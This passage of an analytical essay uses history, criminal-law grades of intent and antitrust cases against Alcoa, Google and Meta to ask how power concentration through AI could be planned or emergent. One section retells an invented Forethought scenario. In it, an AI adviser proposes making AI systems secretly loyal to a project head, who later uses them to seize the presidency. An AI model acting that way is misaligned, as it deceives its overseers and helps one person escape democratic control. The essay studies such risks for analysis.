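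The growth of the tax state passes the replacement test more easily than the events in Venice or Bengal, because a peaceable king would probably have lost his lands to a more warlike one. But some of the concentration was deliberate. In Tilly's account, rulers set out to monopolise force by disarming their rivals at home, including great lords with castles and private armies, even if they didn't foresee the civil service that would come with it.

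Rulers who needed their subjects to pay for wars did not intend to strengthen them. But people who paid could demand something in return, and some of them obtained parliaments, courts and legal rights. They had this leverage because rulers depended on them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this dependence on ordinary people.

War hasn't had this effect everywhere, and Tilly limits his argument to Europe in the last few centuries. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin American governments in the nineteenth century paid for their wars mainly with loans and customs duties, and ended up with debts and weak administrations. Competition between rulers therefore seems to build strong states only when the rulers have to raise money for war from their own people.

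### Do unplanned gains usually become permanent?

The plans in these cases came at very different stages. In Venice, more than three centuries passed between the revival of eastern trade and the first motions to close the council. In Bengal, Clive was discussing British sovereignty within two years of Plassey. European rulers wanted to disarm their rivals from early on, but some of the institutions that made these rulers powerful may never have been planned.

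In all three cases, unplanned gains in power led to deliberate steps that made those gains harder to reverse, and power stayed concentrated. But the original winners clearly kept it only in Venice, where the old families closed the council for their own benefit and still dominated the best trade two hundred years later. In Bengal, British rule lasted, but the Company lost much of its political independence to ministers in London. European rulers kept their armies and tax systems, but many had to share control of them.

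These three cases can't show how often unplanned gains in power become entrenched, since historians study them because power did become concentrated. Estimating that rate would require listing unplanned gains without knowing what followed, then counting how many became entrenched. Even if three cases drawn at random had all ended in entrenchment, the true rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

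In Italy alone, many cases ended differently. Janeković Römer notes that in many Italian cities popular governments passed laws against the great families and persecuted nobles, while other cities fell under the rule of one lord. Dubrovnik closed its council in 1332, but it was under Venetian rule and followed the Venetian model, so it hardly counts as independent evidence. Venice itself would have seemed to be an example of trade dispersing power if its history had been told only up to 1200.

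The Venetian records support a more modest conclusion, that an elite has a motive to exclude newcomers when they start to displace it. They also suggest that this motive may become visible before the exclusion happens. The rest of the council could see from the motions of 1286 what some members wanted, more than ten years before those members got it.

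## What lies between a plan and an accident?

Robert Clive and his fellow officers had a plan at Plassey, but they probably didn't plan to govern Bengal. Concentration of power through AI could be just as hard to sort into planned and unplanned. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) includes a diagram with two axes, one running from power held by AI systems to power held by people, and the other from "power-seeking" to "emergent". Hadshar expects most scenarios to be partly power-seeking and partly emergent, and doubts that distinguishing strictly between the two would help much.

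### A scale from power-seeking to emergent

Hadshar's working test is whether a case is well described as some actor consciously trying to concentrate power. If so, the case is power-seeking. If nobody is planning it but power still ends up extremely concentrated, the case is emergent.

The axis measures intent, not speed or violence. Hadshar places a cabal of politicians who might spend ten years turning a democracy into a dictatorship near the power-seeking end, even though their plan is slow and mostly peaceful. Her example near the emergent end is extremely persuasive AI that arrives before anyone has defences against it, when competing companies fail to agree to withhold it. Most people could lose their influence within months, though nobody planned that. She accepts that speed and violence probably correlate with intent.

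One commenter objected that every lasting system seeks power, because to survive it has to predict its surroundings and act on its predictions, which gives it more control over its future. On this view, the cases Hadshar calls emergent involve slow power-seekers, so the axis should measure time. Hadshar answered with the examples of the politicians and the persuasive AI. She conceded that her concept was messy and that a better one probably existed.

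The commenter uses "seeking" broadly enough to include what bacteria do. That broad sense may help to predict which companies survive, since those that don't keep customers and capital tend to disappear. But it doesn't distinguish the politicians, who would have to abandon their plan if someone exposed it, from the companies, which have no plan to expose.

A different weakness of Hadshar's question is that it invites a yes or no, although she describes a spectrum. "Nobody consciously tried" is true whether a chief executive knew that her decision would ruin every competitor and didn't care, or couldn't have guessed that it would. Criminal lawyers have long had to distinguish between such people.

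### Grades of intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains to computer scientists how the law ranks degrees of culpability. The highest is direct intent, where a person acts in order to cause a result. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knows are virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes. A reckless person consciously takes an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. A blameless accident, which nobody could have expected the person to foresee, ranks below all of these.

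The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have adapted, has four grades of culpability. A person acts purposely if the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and his failure to see it departs grossly from reasonable care.

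Each grade includes those below it, so a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can do it by proving purpose. The Code also applies the grades separately to each element of an offence. That is useful for thinking about power, because managers nearly always buy chips or sign contracts on purpose, but their attitudes to the concentration that follows vary.

A person can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official, because that was his means of exposing it. By the same reasoning, a founder intends to dominate if he sets out to do so because he believes AI will be safe only if his own laboratory dominates. He intends this even if he is unlikely to succeed, just as an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still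 intends to kill.

Recklessness is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which risks are unjustifiable. Ashton points out that no single probability can serve as the threshold, since a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Small risks also add up. Suppose 20 laboratories each take a step with a 5% chance of giving one of them an unassailable lead. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one step does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Every laboratory might reasonably think its own 5% acceptable, so the total risk could be high without anybody being reckless.

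### Means and side effects

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gave a well-known account of how an intended means differs from a side effect that someone merely expects. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his example of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children, and he has worried about it a lot, but he thinks that destroying the plant justifies it. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but on what Bratman calls the commonsense view, only Terror Bomber intends them.

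Andrew Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* lists three features that Bratman finds in intentions and that attitudes like Strategic Bomber's lack. An intention poses a problem, so Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in class. It also rules out conflicting plans, so he can't consistently approve a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school. And it usually leads to effort, so if his bombs miss, he will probably try again. Strategic Bomber has no reason to do any of this, because his mission would still be a complete success if the children were away that day.

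The same test applies to managers who buy up scarce chips. Suppose their competitors find another supplier. If the managers bought the chips to deprive competitors, they have partly failed and may try another way, such as exclusive contracts. If they bought the chips to serve their own customers, knowing that competitors would go short, the new supplier doesn't affect their aim.

Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology and left open how much the distinction matters morally. The distinction also leaves a puzzle about ordinary language. Peet imagines that a billionaire pays a man called Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. It seems right to say that he killed the family intentionally, but wrong to say that he intended to kill them. In experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, most people judged similar cases this way.

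Peet's solution is that people intend one thing rather than another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would gladly spare them if he could still take the money. A company's directors might likewise intend to shut out competitors rather than lose their lead, without otherwise wanting to shut them out. So a critic who says they did it intentionally and a director who says nobody intended it could both be right.

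Courts limit how far defendants can rely on the claim that a harm was only a side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) observes that a narrow idea of intent allows unacceptable outcomes to pass as unintended. In England, a jury can find the intent needed for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. But an action will rarely be virtually certain to concentrate power, because markets and politics are so hard to predict. People who foresee that their actions may do so will more often be taking a risk.

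### Krueger's criticism

Some people who study AI risk have proposed replacing "accident" and "misuse" with the legal grades of culpability. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed intent, oblique intent, recklessness, negligence and accident, and equated only intent with misuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) includes a slide on legal culpability adapted from one of Ashton's.

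Krueger, an AI researcher, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulators stop them, because other people will bear much of the harm. He argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and in some cases almost certainly did, while calling it misuse suggests that they set out to do harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

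Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought that "structural" was more likely to let people off, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often described reality better. He objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options.

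Rob Bensinger raised a problem with the legal terms. A researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. Negligent people are even less likely to think it applies to them, because they haven't noticed the risk. The Code doesn't rely on such feelings, because it compares a person's conduct with what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done.

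Krueger was writing about human extinction, which hardly anybody wants. Many people want power, so applying the grades to power concentration will turn up more cases that involve purpose, though Krueger's selfish risk-takers may still be more common than plotters.

### One decision, five states of mind

Suppose a laboratory develops a model far better than anything on the market, and its directors keep it for internal use for a year. The laboratory's researchers use the model to build a successor, and competitors fall so far behind that they never catch up. Every row of the table has this same decision and outcome.

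| State of mind | Why the directors withhold the model | What they believe about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To leave competitors behind for good | The plan has perhaps one chance in ten of working |
| Knowledge | To keep a dangerous model away from criminals | Competitors are practically certain to fall behind for good |
| Recklessness | To save the cost of preparing a release | Analysts have warned of a one in four chance that competitors never recover, and the directors ignore the warning |
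| Negligence | To save the cost of preparing a release | The directors never consider the question, though any careful board would have |
| Blameless accident | To save the cost of preparing a release | The directors seek good advice, which is that competitors will catch up within months |

The grades don't rank the directors by how likely they think the result is. Those who act with purpose think they will probably fail, while those who act with knowledge are almost sure of the result and may regret it. The negligent and blameless directors at the bottom of the table are equally unaware of what is coming, but the negligent ones didn't take reasonable care to find out.

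The grades don't always match blame either, and moral responsibility is a separate question. The directors who want to keep a dangerous model from criminals rank above those who ignored a warning to save money, although many people would blame them less. Whether the conduct was justified matters to the Code's definition of recklessness but not to its definition of knowledge. Directors who took the one-in-four risk because releasing the model would have endangered thousands of people might not count as reckless. They would then fit none of the five rows, even though they saw the risk and took it.

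The reasons directors give may not show which row the directors belong in. Forethought expects chief executives to ask for unrestricted access to the strongest models, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability. As with safety, they could be sincere or could be using these reasons to hide a plan.

States of mind can also change. If the negligent directors receive a report after six months showing that competitors can't recover, and they still keep the model to themselves, they are then acting with knowledge. The Code similarly treats possession as an act once a person has known he controls a thing for long enough to have given it up. That rule was written for physical things such as drugs, and a market position is harder to give up. But the reasoning also fits someone who discovers that he has more power than he sought and could share it but doesn't.

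### "If the chance comes, I will take it"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. All three apply to a plotter. An opportunist may seize power just as intentionally, but takes the earlier steps for other reasons.

An executive who says "if the chance to take power comes, I will take it" might already have resolved to do so, or he might only be predicting what he would decide. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, illustrates this ambiguity with the statue that comes to dinner in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*. The statement "if Don Giovanni invites the statue, it will dine with him" might mean that the statue has already resolved to dine with him if invited, or that an invitation would cause it to form the intention.

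According to Ferrero, the resolution commits the executive from the moment he makes it. He has to stay ready for the chance, and he can't rationally adopt plans that would prevent him from taking it. If the board proposed removing his emergency powers, he would have a reason to resist. An executive who only predicts that he would be tempted has no such commitment, and might even support the proposal to protect himself from temptation.

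Ferrero also separates conditions that make an action possible from conditions that limit what someone intends. In the opera, Donna Elvira sings that if she finds Don Giovanni, and he doesn't return to her, she will tear out his heart. She has to find him to do it, but only the second condition limits her intention, since she would spare him if he came back. "If the chance comes" is like finding Don Giovanni, because nobody can seize power without a chance. An executive who has resolved to seize power whenever he can therefore simply intends to seize it, even while he waits for a chance.

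Suppose an executive has resolved to take control only if the government is about to start a nuclear war. His intention is more limited than a plotter's, and he would turn down a chance to take control in peacetime. He might even work hard to prevent the crisis. But he also has to prepare for it, and his preparations could look much like the plotter's.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. So a man who plans to take a car only if the owner agrees isn't planning a theft. In *Holloway v. United States*, an accused carjacker argued that he lacked the required intent because he had threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected his defence, though Ashton notes that other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for certain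 crimes. A criminal attempt requires an act as well as an intention, and in English law the act must be "more than merely preparatory".

Some conditional intentions require no preparation, and Ferrero calls these practically idle. An executive with such an intention may behave exactly like a colleague who has never thought about seizing power. The executive himself may not know whether he has resolved to seize power if the condition were met or only predicted that he would.

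### Intentions that come late

Forethought suggests that leaders don't consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity. If so, a safeguard can work by keeping the opportunity from arising, without anyone having to identify plotters in advance. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while moving to seize power. But a leader who hasn't yet thought of seizing power has less reason to remove them.

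Leaders can also put themselves in a position to seize power for reasons that have nothing to do with seizing it. Forethought points out that heads of state and AI executives would benefit immediately from AI systems that obey them personally, because such systems would help them pursue their ordinary goals. Forethought does not assume that these leaders plan to seize power later.

One of its invented scenarios shows how an intention might develop. In 2030, the US government brings frontier AI development into a single project and appoints Nathan Reeves to run it, with very broad authority. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Then he fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. His AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. When the president later tries to escalate a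 conflict with a foreign power, Reeves uses the systems to declare himself head of state.

Nothing in the story shows that Reeves wanted to rule when he accepted the job or replaced the researchers. He may only have wanted faster research, though a careful person would have worried about removing everyone who could object. But by Bratman's account, he does intend to have hidden control when he orders secret loyalty. He gives the order out of fear, and hidden control is his means of dealing with what he fears. He can't excuse that means by pointing to his goal, just as the man who bribed the mayor couldn't.

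It is less clear whether Reeves already intends to rule at that stage. He may have decided to use his control only if officials misused the technology, or he may not have decided anything until the president acted. Someone who knew only the ending would probably assume he had planned it since his appointment. The story is fiction, so it doesn't show how often real leaders would change this way.

The seizure of power may be as hard to date as the intention behind it. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson contrasts abrupt military coups with executive coups, in which a head of state removes one check after another. Observers may at some point agree that the old legal order has gone, but Davidson calls the concept fuzzy. His example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.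 A leader could take many of these steps to win the next argument with a court or a legislature, and recognise only later how few checks remain.

### Plans that no member has

A company can also have an aim that none of its members personally holds. List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that some organisations are themselves agents, distinct from their members. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representations. A well-organised company can do all of this through its reports, budgets and decisions. A crowd of pedestrians who accidentally cause a stampede can't, because nothing organises what they do.

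List's best-known example is a court of three judges. To find a defendant liable for breach of contract, the court must decide that he did a certain thing, that the contract forbade it and that the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so each thinks the defendant isn't liable. But every point has a majority of two to one. If the court votes on each point separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds him liable, even though all three judges think he isn't.

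A board of directors could adopt a policy of dominance that every director would reject. Suppose a three-member board agrees to try to overtake every competitor for good if separate majority votes find the policy affordable, lawful and beneficial to customers. One director doubts only the cost, another only the legality and the third only the benefit. Each would reject the policy as a whole, but each condition passes by two votes to one. Few boards vote like this, but a company may get a similar result by leaving cost to its finance department, legality to its lawyers and customer benefit to its product managers.

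Once the policy exists, however, the directors can read it, and if they carry it out, they do so knowingly. List thinks that individuals may be responsible for enacting a group's decisions, authorising them or designing the organisation, but that their shares of responsibility needn't add up to the group's.

Organisations can cause harm through negligence as well as on purpose. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. An AI company could make a similar mistake about power. One department might know that hundreds of smaller firms depend on a model, while another decides to withdraw it without asking. Neither foresees the effect, though the company has all the information needed to foresee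 it.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs and aims was only a metaphor for those of its members. List replies that social scientists can't explain how companies and states behave without treating them as agents, and that this is a good reason to think they are agents. But List's definition of an agent is so broad that he accepts even a thermostat meets it. A company's continued growth isn't enough to show that it is pursuing dominance.

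Bratman's three features of intention offer a better test. A company with a policy of seeking dominance will assign people to work out how to achieve it, turn down profitable deals that would strengthen a competitor, and try another method when one fails. It may keep doing this after every director who approved the policy has left. A company that grows only because customers like its products has no reason to turn down those deals.

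An industry usually has no such policy, even if every company in it does. Five laboratories might each try to dominate, and the result might be two giants that depend on each other's chips and customers. Both giants planned to gain power, but no organisation planned for them to share it.

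## How does competition law tell a seized monopoly from an earned one?

American judges have had to separate deliberate dominance from other kinds since 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law. Section 2 makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. A company can lawfully have a monopoly, and the courts have spent more than a century working out what else it has to do to commit the offence.

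The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Grinnell Corp* (1966). A company monopolises if it has monopoly power in a market and has wilfully acquired or maintained that power. Growth resulting from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" doesn't count.

Grinnell made plumbing supplies and fire sprinklers. It bought control of the three largest companies running accredited central stations, which monitor burglar and fire alarms at customers' premises. Together they had 87% of that business, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that they gained their power partly through unlawful and exclusionary practices. The second half of the test wasn't hard to apply, because Grinnell had acquired the three companies deliberately.

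"Historic accident" comes close to emergent concentration. The company imagined earlier becomes dominant because customers prefer its AI systems and investors supply cheap capital, so its growth is lawful under the Grinnell test. Its directors may then decide to keep their power, and they may do so by building better systems. But even years after earning its monopoly honestly, the company would break the law if it defended that monopoly with contracts that stop customers from trying a competitor's systems.

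The word "wilfully" makes it difficult to tell a seized monopoly from an earned one, because a manager who improves a product or builds a factory also acts on purpose, and usually hopes to take customers from rivals.

### Alcoa and the opportunities it kept taking

The most famous attempt to deal with this difficulty is Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). The company, Alcoa, had patents that lawfully kept competitors out of aluminium production until 1909. It also had unlawful contracts, including some in which power companies promised not to sell electricity to any other aluminium maker. A court order ended those contracts in 1912, but Alcoa remained the only American producer of new aluminium for the next 28 years.

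Hand first had to decide how much of the market Alcoa controlled. The trial judge had counted recycled aluminium as competition and left out the metal that Alcoa made into finished goods itself, which gave Alcoa a share of about 33%. Including that metal raised the share to about 64%. Hand also excluded recycled metal, because Alcoa had originally produced it and could allow for its return when deciding how much to make. That left only imports as competition and put Alcoa's share above 90%. Hand thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% doubtful and 33% certainly too little, so the finding of monopoly depended on which metal he counted.

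He then considered whether the monopoly might have been "thrust upon" Alcoa, and gave three ways a company can innocently become a monopolist. A market may be too small to support more than one efficient plant, a change in taste or costs may drive out all but one company, or one company may outlast its competitors through superior skill, foresight and industry. These cases resemble the natural monopolies, lucky survivors and well-run firms in the economic models described earlier.

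Hand thought Alcoa didn't fit because it had worked to stay alone in the industry. Its American output grew about 10% a year, from under 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. One or two others tried to enter the industry, but Alcoa always had new capacity ready first. Alcoa said it had never excluded anyone. Hand replied that he could think of no more effective exclusion than to "embrace each new opportunity as it opened" and face every newcomer with a great organisation already in place.

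This describes an opportunist, and Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had done nothing morally wrong since 1912. Its profits over half a century had averaged only about 10% on capital. The replacement test would probably have favoured Alcoa too, since most managers would build more plants if demand kept growing. But Hand asked whether Alcoa could have avoided its monopoly. He thought it could, because nothing had compelled it to keep doubling its capacity before others entered, even if almost anyone would have made the same choice.

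Hand said he was disregarding intent because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, he required something like knowledge, not purpose. For steps that fall short of monopoly, he still required the government to prove a specific intent to monopolise, because such steps may be harmless in themselves and are illegal only as part of a plan.

The government failed to prove the charges that depended on Alcoa's motives. It accused the company of buying deposits of bauxite, or aluminium ore, to keep them from competitors. The purchases were innocent if Alcoa believed it would need the ore. Its chairman, Arthur Davis, testified for seven weeks, and the trial judge, who watched him throughout, found him candid. The Second Circuit refused to overrule that judgement. It rejected a similar charge about water-power sites partly because Alcoa's output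 had grown so much that buying spare sites looked sensible. An AI laboratory accused of hoarding chips would offer the same defence, that it expected to need them.

Critics have long complained that Hand punished Alcoa for serving its customers. Alan Greenspan, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 1961 essay that the company's crime was being too efficient. If building capacity ahead of demand counts as exclusion, a dominant company can avoid liability only by leaving some customers waiting until a competitor appears. Hand accepted that a company urged to compete shouldn't be punished for winning, but it is hard to see how a company in Alcoa's position could have won and also satisfied him.

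### From motives to conduct

Later courts narrowed what counts as exclusion but kept Hand's view that a monopolist's motives matter little. In *United States v. Griffith* (1948), a cinema chain owned the only cinema in some towns and faced competition in others. It negotiated for films in all its towns together, so a distributor who wanted to reach the towns where the chain had no competitor had to favour it elsewhere too. The Supreme Court held that using monopoly power to shut out competition was unlawful, even if the chain had gained that power lawfully and had no specific intent.

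In 1980, the FTC retreated from Hand's view of expansion. The chemical company DuPont had found a cheaper way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and its documents laid out a plan to build enough capacity to capture most of the growth in demand. The FTC dismissed the case because the new plant made sense given DuPont's lower costs and the demand it expected. On that reasoning, a company can lawfully carry out a written plan to dominate, provided that each step would be good business anyway.

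The modern method comes from the government's case against Microsoft, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2001. The government first has to show that the company's conduct harms competition and thereby consumers. Harm to one competitor isn't enough. The company can then offer a legitimate reason for the conduct, for example that it makes the product work better. If the company does so, the government has to rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The judges said they focused on the effect of the conduct and that evidence of intent was useful only for predicting its likely effect. So a memo calling a contract a way to keep rivals off people's computers matters mainly as evidence of what the contract is likely to do, since whoever wrote the memo probably understood the contract.

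Judges have good reasons to distrust evidence of motive. In 1989, an appeals court ruled for the egg producer Rose Acre Farms even though one of its executives had told a competitor that its days were numbered. The court reasoned that Rose Acre's low prices could never have paid off by winning it a monopoly, and that energetic competitors usually want to take all the business they can. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that even an "act of pure malice" against a competitor doesn't violate the antitrust laws without something more. A rule that depended on hostile memos would also mostly catch companies whose employees write carelessly.

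Since *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a plaintiff alleging attempted monopolisation has had to prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff, his main competitor at Dallas, and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20%. Braniff's head, who was recording the call, didn't agree, and no prices rose. An appeals court still held that the proposal could be an attempt to monopolise, because Crandall's words left little doubt about his intent and the two airlines carried most of Dallas's passengers.

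Competition law puts more weight on a company's intent when judging an attempt to monopolise than when judging an established monopoly. Economists can measure the effects of an established monopoly, but before one exists, intent may be the best sign of where the conduct is heading. Intent alone isn't enough, though. A start-up with 2% of its market and a written plan to monopolise it commits no offence, because it has no dangerous probability of success.

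### Google and Meta

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google handled about 89% of American searches on general search engines and about 95% of those made on phones. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, mostly to Apple, other phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. These contracts covered roughly half of all general searches in the United States.

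Sandeep Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, but he writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that Google captured the market by making a superior tool. Judge Mehta also thought Google had the best search engine. But a search engine improves by learning from what its users click on, and the contracts kept rivals from getting enough users to catch up. Under *Grinnell*, Google had acquired its power innocently but maintained it unlawfully. An urn model with a power above 1 might have produced the same market without any contracts, and Google's lawyers similarly argued that partners chose it for its quality. To hold Google liable, the judge didn't need to find that it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts.

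Google's motives hardly affected the result. The government asked the judge to penalise the company for failing to keep employees' chat messages, which might have revealed their motives. The judge did not excuse Google, but he declined to penalise it because doing so would not have changed his decision on liability.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app. He let Google keep paying for default positions, partly because AI chatbots had begun to give it real competition.

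Neither side is satisfied with the outcome of the Google search case. Google argues on appeal that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but end Google's revenue-sharing payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states add that if those payments continue, Google could buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Their argument concerns entrenchment, because money from an unlawful advantage can pay for a lawful one. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want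 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

The FTC lost its case against Meta, which owns Facebook. It said Meta had monopolised "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. The FTC had unusually good evidence of intent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2008 that it is better to buy than compete, and before the Instagram purchase he discussed neutralising a potential competitor.

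Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on 18 November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta currently had monopoly power, regardless of whether it had it in 2012, and the judge found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC had left both out of the market because people don't mainly use them to keep up with friends, but people no longer use Facebook and Instagram mainly for that either. Meta says friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). In October 2026 the FTC asked an appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

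Meta won even though its chief executive had written about buying competitors, while the company that had built the best product lost. Using these verdicts to identify which company had planned to seize a monopoly would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases. Meta won because the FTC couldn't prove that it has a monopoly today, which doesn't show that it had no plan.

Even successful cases haven't led to break-ups. A second judge found that Google had illegally monopolised advertising technology, but in a ruling released in September 2026 she too declined to order a sale. Federal agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, though trials of Amazon and Apple are still ahead (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). AI companies have also begun to bring competition cases. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI,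 alleging that Apple's choice of ChatGPT as the chatbot built into the iPhone unlawfully shut out competitors.

### European rules that start from size

European Union law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. In a 1983 case about the tyre maker Michelin, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. It has this responsibility whether it became dominant through brilliance, luck or scheming. It may still compete by offering better products, but it may have to avoid loyalty discounts or exclusive contracts that a smaller competitor could use freely. Unlike American law, European law also forbids a dominant company from charging unfair prices.

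Intent still matters when a low price could have an innocent explanation. In *AKZO* (1991), the Court of Justice considered a dominant company that sells at a loss. Suppose that making one more unit costs €6 and that the full cost per unit, including a share of the factory, is €10. A price of €5 is presumed to be an abuse because the company would lose less by not making the unit. A price of €8 helps pay for the factory, so it is an abuse only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

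The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has applied them to AI. In December 2025 it began investigating whether Meta was abusing its position by keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. Two months later it told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access during the investigation. The Commission didn't need to show that Meta had gained WhatsApp's billions of users improperly.

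The Digital Markets Act, a law of 2022, doesn't require an abuse either. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three numerical tests:

- annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service offered in at least three member states
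- at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and at least 10,000 business users a year
- user numbers above those levels in each of the last three years

The company can argue that it isn't really a gatekeeper, but not that it never meant to become one.

A threshold is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but lawmakers have to guess in advance which numbers will matter. They set the gatekeeper thresholds with consumer platforms in mind. The law also covers cloud computing, yet neither Amazon Web Services nor Microsoft Azure meets those thresholds. The Commission can also designate a company on qualitative grounds, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into both services (European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025)).

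In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission takes the preliminary view that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should both be gatekeepers. Its reasons include large and entrenched user bases, high switching costs and investment that seems to have outpaced competitors'. AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud service, and AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. The Commission is treating these mechanisms of increasing returns as grounds for regulation in themselves, without accusing either company of doing anything to bring them about.

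The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that often opposes such rules, objects that the Commission is confusing gatekeeping with size. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* notes that these would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria, and argues that the Commission must prove each condition, including that the service is an "important gateway". The objection has some force for cloud computing. A shop that rents servers from Amazon usually reaches its customers through its own website, so Amazon is more like its landlord than its gatekeeper. But Amazon can still have a lot of power over the shop if switching providers would be too expensive.

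The European Commission had not announced a decision to designate AWS or Azure as gatekeepers by early December 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote on 6 December that two unnamed sources still expected the designation. It would give the companies six months to comply with duties that include letting customers move their data and connect other companies' services (Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*). The law has no separate category for AI models, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that sells access to a model unless the product also fits one of the service categories the law lists, such as search engines or virtual assistants.

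### When parallel behaviour becomes an agreement

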